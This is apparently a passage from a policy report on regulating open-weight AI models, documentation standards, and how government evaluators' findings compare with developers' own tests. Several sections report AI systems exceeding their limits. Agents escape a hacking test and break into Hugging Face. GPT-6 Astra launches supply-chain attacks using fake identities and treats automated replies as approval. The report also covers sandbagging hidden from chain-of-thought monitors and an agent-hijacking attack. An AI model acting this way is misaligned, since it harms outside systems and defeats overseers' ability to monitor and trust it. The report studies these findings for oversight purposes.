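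A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it goes out of date as training improves. NTIA gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its data, tested abilities and number of users. NTIA drew up a similar list for the same purpose.

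The European rule is clearer than the American one, and treats open and closed models the same once they are capable enough. It also applies to foreign suppliers in the EU market. But once a dangerous model is public, the Commission cannot recall the copies by imposing penalties.

Britain has no comparable rule. AISI can only advise developers, and the government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use implies that developers remain free to publish weights. In NTIA's terms, Britain monitors open models closely but has no public threshold for doing more.

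### The case for promoting openness

One economic argument for open weights is that they spare small firms the cost of training a model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that open models can also serve more specialised needs, because anyone can build a harness for them, the software that fits a model to a particular task. The developer of a closed model will build only a limited number of harnesses.

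The security argument for open weights is also serious. The industry letter points out that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. A company can run an open model inside its own network to look for weaknesses without sharing its confidential code.

Amodei accepts much of the economic case but doubts that wider access always favours defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter's argument is much more convincing for software, because a company can often fix a flaw within days. A policy that suits a model's hacking abilities may therefore be wrong for its abilities in biology.

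The Decoder noted that many signatories have commercial reasons to support openness. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to open models. But Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so commercial interest is a poor basis for choosing between the arguments.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open models carry risks but wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority, arguing that otherwise China will control the systems that much of the world uses. The House committees propose a national programme that would give developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. A competitive American model with better safeguards could help ordinary users, though a criminal could still remove the safeguards. If the programme brought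 open models closer to the best closed ones, it would also shorten the warning time that governments rely on.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that Europe would replace one form of dependence with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically.

### The case for monitoring

The best evidence for monitoring is that NTIA was probably right in 2024. It found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. A ban would have denied researchers and businesses two years of access to models that now look weak, with little benefit to security.

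The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* favours managing risks based on evidence over treating open models as the problem. This approach lets a government set different policies for different fields and tighten them as the evidence changes. It also places fewer demands on developers whose models are far from dangerous, including most universities and start-ups.

Monitoring is a policy only if some finding would change what the government does. Without a threshold for action, officials can respond to every new finding by calling for more evidence, and a government that intends to monitor ends up accepting whatever developers release.

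### The case for releasing in tiers

A tiered system offers options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing a model's openness on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights available only to verified users.

A developer with three models could publish the weights of the weakest, give the weights of the middle one to vetted hospitals and universities, and offer the strongest only through its own service. Most users would lose little, since few tasks need the strongest model. The developer could widen access later if tests and experience were reassuring.

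The middle tier is the most difficult because weights are easy to copy. NTIA cited Meta's first LLaMA model, whose weights leaked online in 2023 even though Meta had given them only to approved researchers. Once many organisations have the weights, the least careful one determines how secure they are. Tiers work best when approved users access the most dangerous models through a secure server, without receiving the weights.

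### The case for restricting models above a threshold

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes requiring open models to pass the same review as closed ones and banning those that fail. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would exempt it from the federal review. That exemption seems hard to justify, because a developer gives up control of a model by publishing its weights.

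Amodei also wants compulsory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but opposes banning open models as a category. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The two proposals are more similar than they appear, because compulsory testing achieves little if a developer may publish a model that fails.

One objection is that testing an open model is pointless when users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can get round the safeguards of closed models too. This understates the difference, since the developer of a closed model can still fix it and ban users. The full-access audit that AISI favours is a better answer to the objection, because a test of the modified model remains relevant after release.

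NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before the government restricted access to open models, because restrictions would burden the many people who use the models legitimately. The software industry is already preparing to resist restrictions. Dille (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, that the Business Software Alliance told Congress every sector benefits from these models, partly through lower costs.

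### Developers in other countries

The strongest objection to any national restriction is that developers in other countries can ignore it. The most capable open models are Chinese, and the House committees found that the United States lacks a competitive alternative at a similar price and performance. An American ban on publishing weights would therefore mainly affect weaker models, while criminals could still download stronger ones from abroad. A ban on using Chinese models would have a similar flaw because, as Amodei notes, the people likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses.

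MacCarthy responds that laws against guns and illegal images also fail to stop every offender, but still make the prohibited items harder to get. American law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and without them a banned model would be much less convenient to find and run. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can work after publication if governments apply them at the right points. Computing power is a plausible point of control because the recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, and few criminals own that many. But restricting access to computing power would delay criminals only until smaller models gained the same abilities, and it would not stop someone with access to a data centre in an uncooperative country.

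Governments can also use access to their markets to get foreign developers to comply with safety rules. MacCarthy wants the United States to require safety reviews for every model sold there. American customers already respond to political pressure. Cursor, a coding company that built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. Losing American sales would matter less to a developer that gives its weights away and earns most of its money elsewhere.

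Amodei and MacCarthy both conclude that effective control needs China's cooperation. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from a pandemic. China may also have its own reasons to restrict releases. In October 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) saw as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models, American and European rules would cover a much larger share of the most capable open models, and the argument that national limits are futile would be much weaker.

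## What developers are asked to disclose about a model

A government can let developers publish a model's weights and still ask them to document the model. The documentation covers how the developer made the model, what it is for and how it performed in tests. Good documentation and open weights do not always go together.

Meta disclosed less about the training data for Llama 2 than for LLaMA, the first model in the series, even though it released Llama 2 more widely. In early 2023 Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, but the model card broke down the training data by source, with 67% from a cleaned collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. A few months later Meta let the public download Llama 2, whose model card described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, with nothing from Meta's own products. Goodman (2024) compared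 these documents for NTIA in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* and found disclosure about closed models just as uneven. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size or explain how it had built the training data. By contrast, Anthropic's documents for Mythos 5, a closed model from 2026, list several vulnerabilities that AISI had found.

### American guidance since 2023

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary method for managing the risks of any AI system. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It advises developers to record a system's purpose, the limits of its knowledge, the test sets and metrics they used, and the risks that remain. NIST is revising the framework because the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

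NIST completed AI 600-1, a companion profile for generative AI, in July 2024 (Akin, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources*, 2024). It covers 12 risks and adds advice on recording where training data came from. Three of the risks (harmful bias, information integrity and environmental impacts) overlap with the subjects NIST has to remove from the framework, so the profile may have to change too. Neither the profile nor the framework has separate rules for open-weight developers. Both advise monitoring a system in use, which these developers cannot do for copies on other people's machines.

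NTIA published its accountability report in March 2024, four months before its report on open weights. It drew on more than 1,400 comments and described accountability as a chain in which information allows outsiders to evaluate a system, and evaluations lead to consequences through regulation, lawsuits or lost customers. Many commenters wanted developers to record their design choices, training data and test results for each version. Goodman found that the lack of a standard format made it hard to tell whether a gap in a document came from the system or an executive's decision. She also pointed out that developers often know little about how other companies use their models, a problem that is worse for open-weight developers. The report's recommendations were not binding, and Trump has since revoked the executive order behind much of the federal work it relied on.

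NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of AI 800-1, asks for much more detail. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the close of comments as the latest step in December 2025.

For each practice it recommends, NIST lists records that would show whether a developer had followed it. Before training, the developer describes who might misuse the model, what steps they would take and where the model would help. For each capability test, the developer records the tasks, the results, a sample of the data and the method, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For red-teaming, it records the testers' expertise, time and level of access, which helps a reader judge how thorough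 the testing was. The developer also records why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. Much of this can stay private, but NIST recommends regular public transparency reports, such as with each major version.

According to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST revised the second draft to be more useful to open-model developers and to apply to them proportionately. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. A developer that cannot monitor its users can still set up a channel for reports of misuse, ask hosting sites to look for it, and plan for incidents in which it cannot withdraw access. NIST also suggests offering a model through an API before publishing the weights, so that the developer can learn from real use while it can still decide not to publish them.

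### A standard for documentation

NIST's newest project, AI 300-1, deals only with documentation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) reported that NIST released a first draft in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. NIST will revise the draft and submit it to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

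*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides one template for datasets and another for models. The basic model template has eight headings, but only the first, which identifies the model, is compulsory. A company could therefore claim conformance for a document that names the model but omits its data and tests. A stricter "default profile" also requires a short description, a version number for the document and, in most cases where outsiders can use the model, its licence terms. It recommends information on training and evaluation but does not require it.

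The template is the same for open and closed models, but it suits open ones better. NIST defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which is roughly what people download when a model is open. The definition leaves out the filters around a closed model, which are a large part of its protection. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for more guidance on whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation practices for whole systems are less mature, and that NIST found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. Starting with the model alone is reasonable, but a reader of such a document would not learn how well a closed model's filters work.

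### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act makes much of this documentation compulsory for general-purpose models. The developer must prepare technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. It covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, training and testing methods, test results, computing power and energy use, and the origin and selection of the data. Companies that build on the model receive less information, but it must be enough for them to understand what the model can and cannot do. The public gets only a summary of the training data.

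Developers who qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption must still publish a summary of their model's training data, a subject that Llama 2's model card covered in one sentence.

The table compares the American drafts with the European rules on six items that a reader would want to find.

| Item | AI 300-1 draft, default profile | AI 800-1 draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Recommended | Publish sources and filtering criteria when possible | Public summary; details for the regulator |
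| Intended use | Recommended | Tell companies that build on the model how to manage misuse | For the regulator and companies that build on the model |
| Test methods | Recommended | Record enough detail to repeat each test | For the regulator, in more detail if the model poses systemic risk |
| Test results | Recommended | Publish as far as public safety allows | For the regulator, in more detail if the model poses systemic risk |
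| Known limits | Recommended if users might not notice them | Explain the uncertainties in each test | For companies that build on the model |
| Changes since release | Change log optional | Update the public report regularly | Keep the documentation up to date |

### Checking two models from 2026

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model from spring 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a closed model from that summer. Their developers left different items on the list undisclosed.

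DeepSeek's technical report includes test results, but not for the three benchmarks on which CAISI found V4 furthest behind, one of which is public. From DeepSeek's scores alone, a buyer would not learn about some of the model's main limits. (Whether the scores that developers do publish can be trusted is a separate question.)

OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6 list vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISI. Readers cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing or OpenAI left out what it found. NIST's documentation draft has an optional field for outside evaluations, including who carried them out, what they covered and what access the evaluators had. Filling it in would clear up most of the doubt.

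Changes since release are also hard to follow, for different reasons. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers for about two weeks before releasing it more widely. A good change log would show whether the company altered the model in between, but under NIST's definition it would not have to cover the filters. DeepSeek can keep a log for its official version of V4, but not for copies that other people have modified. Whoever modifies a copy has to document it, and NIST also makes it optional to state which model the copy came from. A company such as Cursor could therefore build a product on a Chinese open-weight model and conform to the draft without mentioning that model.

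Training data is the hardest item to check, because neither the weights nor API access shows what data a model was trained on. AISI wrote in August 2025 that OpenAI had not published enough about its data filtering for outsiders to judge how well it worked. A useful entry for either model would list the main data sources and the dangerous subjects the developer tried to remove. For intended use, a list of unsuitable uses would be more informative than a list of suitable ones, since both models can attempt almost any text task.

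### Using government purchasing

None of this federal guidance requires companies to document anything, but a large customer can insist on documentation. Goodman recommended in 2024 that the federal government require its suppliers to follow recognised AI risk-management practices, partly because these practices might then spread to the rest of the economy.

In 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The agreement supports USAi, a platform where agencies can try different models. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that CAISI will help GSA choose benchmarks, interpret results and test models in real federal work. CAISI and GSA also plan to produce "guidelines and checklists" for other agencies. NIST describes this as evaluation at the procurement stage, when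 a supplier has the most reason to answer questions.

GSA separately proposed a contract clause that would let the government test suppliers' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The last term is so vague that suppliers might not know what to document. GSA did not tell FedScoop whether it would publish its assessments.

The agreement, as announced, concerns testing more than documents, but GSA could use NIST's documentation draft to ask suppliers for more disclosure. The draft lets anyone write a profile that makes optional fields compulsory. GSA could write one for federal purchases that requires test methods, known limits and a change log, and refuse to buy a model without them. This would need no new standard, and a supplier could easily give the same document to its other customers.

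Purchasing gives the government much less influence over developers who release their weights for free. An agency that uses an open-weight model may get it from a cloud company, which signs the contract but knows little about the training data. The government has also restricted its own use of DeepSeek's models, so DeepSeek has few federal sales to lose. Purchasing rules would mainly affect American companies that sell closed models.

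### Objections to disclosure

Documentation takes staff time, and small developers have the least of it. Amironesei and Dunietz accept that it can delay a release, and advise developers to keep records as they work and to refer to existing dataset documents instead of rewriting them. They also report that many in industry expect a common format to save time. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for standards "grounded in operational realities". SIIA, a software trade association, wanted NIST to label misuse practices "aspirational" where it could not yet give technical guidance. That label is fair for estimates of how likely an attack is, but developers already know their data sources and test settings, so a lack of guidance is a poor reason to leave those out.

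Trade secrets are a more serious problem, since a detailed account of the training data could help a competitor. The usual answer is to give different readers different amounts of detail, as the EU does. NIST tells developers to leave proprietary information out of public documents, but if they cannot disclose a dataset, it still wants them to describe the characteristics that readers need to know. A breakdown by source can fit in one line, as it does in LLaMA's model card. However, developers decide what counts as proprietary, and unless a regulator or customer can see the full version, nobody can check whether the withheld information is a trade secret or merely embarrassing.

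Some details would also help attackers. NIST therefore recommends that developers describe safeguards only in as much detail as they can without making them ineffective, and summarise red-team results at a high level. The same concern affects how much governments publish about their own tests. Secrecy protects an open-weight model less, because attackers can study their own copies for as long as they like. Filtered training data is an exception, because an attacker with a precise list of what the developer removed would know what to put back. Naming only the broad subject, such as virology, reveals much less.

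The hardest objection to answer is that companies will fill in the forms without disclosing anything meaningful. Goodman compared idiosyncratic technical documents to dense privacy notices, which put a heavy burden on the reader, and wrote that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable. A standard format helps because a blank next to "known limits" is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a 100-page report. But NIST's draft lets developers drop optional headings, so readers may not notice that anything is missing. NIST could improve the draft by requiring every heading and letting developers write "not disclosed", with a reason.

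## Comparing government results with developers' own assessments

Most of the test results in a model's documentation come from its developer, so independent results are most useful when readers can compare the two. The best-documented comparison so far is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, because the company published findings from AISI alongside its own.

### How developers assess their own models

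Leading developers publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will apply at each level. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), recent models have crossed thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under these frameworks. Developers report the test results for each major model in a document usually called a system card.

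OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a framework turns test scores into a decision. In biology, a model is rated "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a new one. One of the four tests for High has 322 questions about virology laboratory problems. Virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.8%. On a test about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%. Because Astra passed three of the four thresholds, OpenAI treated it as High. It passed none of the thresholds for Critical in biology, but it was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in hacking.

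Scoring rules can decide whether a model crosses a capability threshold. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and refused many of the rest. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%, above the 80% threshold. This was a cautious choice, since a model may refuse questions it could answer, but another company could have scored the same answers differently and reported a less capable model.

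After the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

Developers also invite private testers. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Four other organisations looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days and found little misbehaviour. It did not consider this substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), because the testing period was short and Astra's output often mentioned being tested.

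### What developers gain and what only they can see

A developer chooses the thresholds and tests, scores the answers, writes the report and decides whether to release the model, and it loses money if it decides against release. It can benefit from this without falsifying anything, by choosing favourable tests, as DeepSeek seems to have done for V4 Pro.

Developers may also be slow to report their own failures. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal hacking tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

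Still, OpenAI's account of Astra includes unfavorable results. When OpenAI told the model to underperform on tests and hide it, the company's monitors usually missed it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this on its own, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Six days after the release, the company added a warning that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

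Developers have evidence that governments lack. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue every task from the same point. Software then checked the runs for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. An outside tester could not run this experiment without the company's private records.

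Developers also have more computing power and time. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours on high-end chips. AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors could oversee Astra when it worked as an agent. The service AISI used was also missing up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning on long simulated hacking tasks.

Government evaluators have some advantages over developers. The AI Security Institute argued in October 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. They can also run the same tests on competing companies' models.

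### Repeating the developer's tests

The simplest check is to rerun a developer's test, as CAISI did when it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. A matching result suggests that the developer reported its score honestly. But rerunning a test does not show whether it is a good measure of the ability it is meant to test.

AISI and the American institute jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, which gave the companies a second opinion on their models. Customers did not see the findings until AISI published them, on 19 November 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18 December 2024 for o1, when both models were already public.

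Agreement between governments and developers is more convincing when it comes from different tests. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to give wrong answers on purpose and to hide this from a monitor that read only their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberately wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

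AISI instead gave the models rules about how to write their reasoning. Astra followed the rules in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. AISI also measured each model's time horizon, which is the difficulty of the mathematics problems it could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. It was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

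Both sets of results suggest that reading Astra's reasoning is a less reliable way to supervise it. But AISI did not test whether the model could evade monitors, so most of the direct evidence on that question comes from OpenAI.

### Adding tests that the developer did not run

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, are the best example of a government adding to a developer's tests. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved further on short hacking puzzles and significantly on multi-step attacks. This result was consistent with Anthropic's own caution, since the company was already limiting the model to selected organisations.

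Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, succeeding in two of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the recent gains in hacking ability were not limited to one company's models. A developer that tests only its own models cannot establish this. The finding matters to governments because restricting one company would not contain the ability.

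AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range simulates the well-defended network of a fictional research company, and that its builders did not plant a route for attackers. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

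GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of about 80% could plausibly succeed in all 12 runs, but the improvement over Sol is too large to be luck.

OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra could attack well-protected software. In one of its tests, the model found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version, which had stronger protections. AISI's test added evidence that the model could combine many steps to take over a whole network.

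The test also had weaknesses. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, a standard Windows protection was off, and no security team was responding to the attack. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

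### Finding faults that the developer repairs

A government test can also help a company directly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, in July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version.

CAISI found two new security flaws. At first its experts thought that other protections would stop attackers from using them. The experts then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to.

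OpenAI missed this attack in its own security testing. The attack needed expertise in both ordinary software security and AI agents. The company presented the case as an example of working with outside evaluators to find and fix flaws.

Both institutes also worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse, and Anthropic described similar work. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI credits the two companies with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Governments have probably changed products most through this kind of testing. But evidence that a company fixes small flaws does not show how it would respond to a test that cast doubt on the whole release.

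### Reaching a less favourable result

One of OpenAI's main claims about GPT-6 Astra was that it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's tests of unsanctioned attacks gave a much less favourable result.

OpenAI tested whether the models would stay within the limits of a hacking exercise. It chose very difficult tasks and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test system. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did.

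AISI also gave the models difficult hacking tasks. It told them that earlier attempts had failed and made it look as if someone had left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet and everything on it, so no real system was at risk. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks on open-source software outside the exercise. In some runs, Astra created fake identities, made useful contributions to win the trust of a project's developers, and then submitted malicious code.

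Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card, published almost four weeks earlier, gives a different figure from AISI's testing. It reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and 29.2% figures are not directly comparable.

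| Question | OpenAI's result for Astra | AISI's result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stay within the limits of a hacking task? | Better than Sol: it never attacked the planted target | Worse than Sol: it completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs |
| Can it control its written reasoning? | More than Sol | More than Sol |
| Can it attack well-protected systems? | Yes: a browser and an operating system | Yes: a simulated company network |

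Both results in the first row may be correct. OpenAI's test, built after the Hugging Face incident, covered only two planted services. OpenAI also penalises cheating during training, which may teach a model to avoid familiar kinds of misconduct but not others. AISI's scenario was different enough to expose one of the other kinds.

Another possible explanation is that Astra attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, which would make the result weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. However, in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they attacked. OpenAI's tests have the opposite problem, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

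Astra also sometimes asked for permission, which the earlier models never did. It usually got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after recognising that the reply was probably automated. This is some improvement on attacking without asking, but an operator could not rely on it. AISI's other results were more favourable. It found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research unprompted.

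OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's finding on the day of the release. But the finding appears deep in the document, and the opening summary describes the model as better aligned without mentioning AISI's finding. The section on AISI's test also does not compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could not see that Astra had done worse until AISI published its own account on 28 September.

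*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also questions OpenAI's interpretation, arguing that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment could be a warning sign.

### Whether a government result has stopped a release

No government test result is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled the release of a leading model. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that it would carry out unsanctioned attacks, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had a reasonable defence, since AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. OpenAI had also added a system that monitors most of Astra's work with tools and can pause it, but the company itself decided that these protections were enough.

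The White House restricted Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June, but no published test result explains either decision. Because the federal review is secret, a test result could also have changed a release without the public learning of it.

By contrast, OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report of 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

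This is good evidence that self-assessment can have consequences. It also shows the advantage of being able to act on a result, because OpenAI could stop the release without persuading anyone outside the company. But the company could also set a lower standard next time, and outsiders would have little basis to object.

Government results have had more influence on defenders. *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that after the Zero Energy test the NCSC urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take old systems offline if they cannot maintain them properly. A government can give such advice whether or not the developer agrees with the test.

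### The White House accord and AISI's best-practice paper

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that companies should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not get into other systems in unintended ways.
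2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers a danger that a test shortly before release can miss. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* points out that a model may cause harm before its release, through misuse by staff, theft or its own actions. The Hugging Face break-in is an example. The board committee could also help by giving an auditor someone to report to other than the managers responsible for the launch.

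The accord's weakest part is that companies can choose their own auditors and agree with them on what to examine. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither establishes a common, government-appointed auditor nor requires a particular testing method. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work.

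Two weeks later, AISI published its own proposals in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that some risks now appear during development. AISI wants to work with developers on the technical controls it considers most urgent. It is "not seeking to mandate requirements", although the resulting practices could later inform formal standards.

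Neither document makes a government responsible for checking companies or their auditors. The accord has auditors check the companies, with no public body overseeing them. AISI's paper gives the institute an advisory role. Its advice could still matter to auditors, because they need an agreed standard for judging companies, and at present a company can largely write its own.

Two proposals would give governments a role in checking the auditors. The draft Great American AI Act includes a scheme to certify them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a British scheme in which AISI would help set the requirements and the UK Accreditation Service, which already accredits testing bodies in other fields, would certify the firms.

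### Who should do the checking

Critics can argue that government testing gives companies credibility they have not earned. A company can announce that AISI tested its model, and many customers will assume it passed, although AISI does not pass or fail models. Companies see a commercial benefit, and OpenAI's account of the 2025 tests listed increased adoption of AI among the results of such partnerships. Voluntary testing may also make a law seem less necessary, even though companies can ignore the findings.

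The Astra case partly supports this criticism, because OpenAI released the model despite an unfavourable result. But AISI also gave the public evidence against one of OpenAI's main claims, including a comparison that OpenAI had not published. Government testing is much more likely to mislead people when only the company describes the results.

Supporters of government testing reply that it is the only outside check without a commercial stake. A private evaluator may want a developer to hire it again, which gives it a reason to soften its conclusions. AISI doesn't depend on such contracts, but its need for access and CAISI's duty to promote American AI are also conflicts of interest. Government tests can also cause harm, as happened in July when AISI lost control of agents.

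One argument for independent private auditors is that a few public institutes cannot examine every model throughout its development, while a larger group of auditors could specialise. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) reported that participants in their discussion generally agreed that independent evaluation should extend beyond government institutes. Private auditors may also get deeper access than governments. OpenAI's November agreement lets four of them see source code and training data for some tasks, which a company may hesitate to show a government.

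So far, though, private testers have worked under tight limits. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and it could not compare Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.6 Sol's because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. Apollo reported these limits, but a less scrupulous firm could have presented the same results as showing that the model was safe. An auditor's independence therefore depends on enough time and access, and on the freedom to publish unwelcome conclusions.

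A combination of private auditing and government testing would probably work best. Private auditors could follow a model through its development, while governments tested for dangers that require secret knowledge to assess and repeated a sample of the auditors' work. Repeating a sample would take far fewer staff than testing every model from scratch, and auditors would know that the government might catch a careless result. But government testers would need the same access as the auditors, which neither AISI nor CAISI can currently demand.

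## Publishing results or keeping them secret

A government test can correct a developer's account of its model only if people outside the government and the company see the result. Testers have several options, from publishing nearly everything they found to classifying it.

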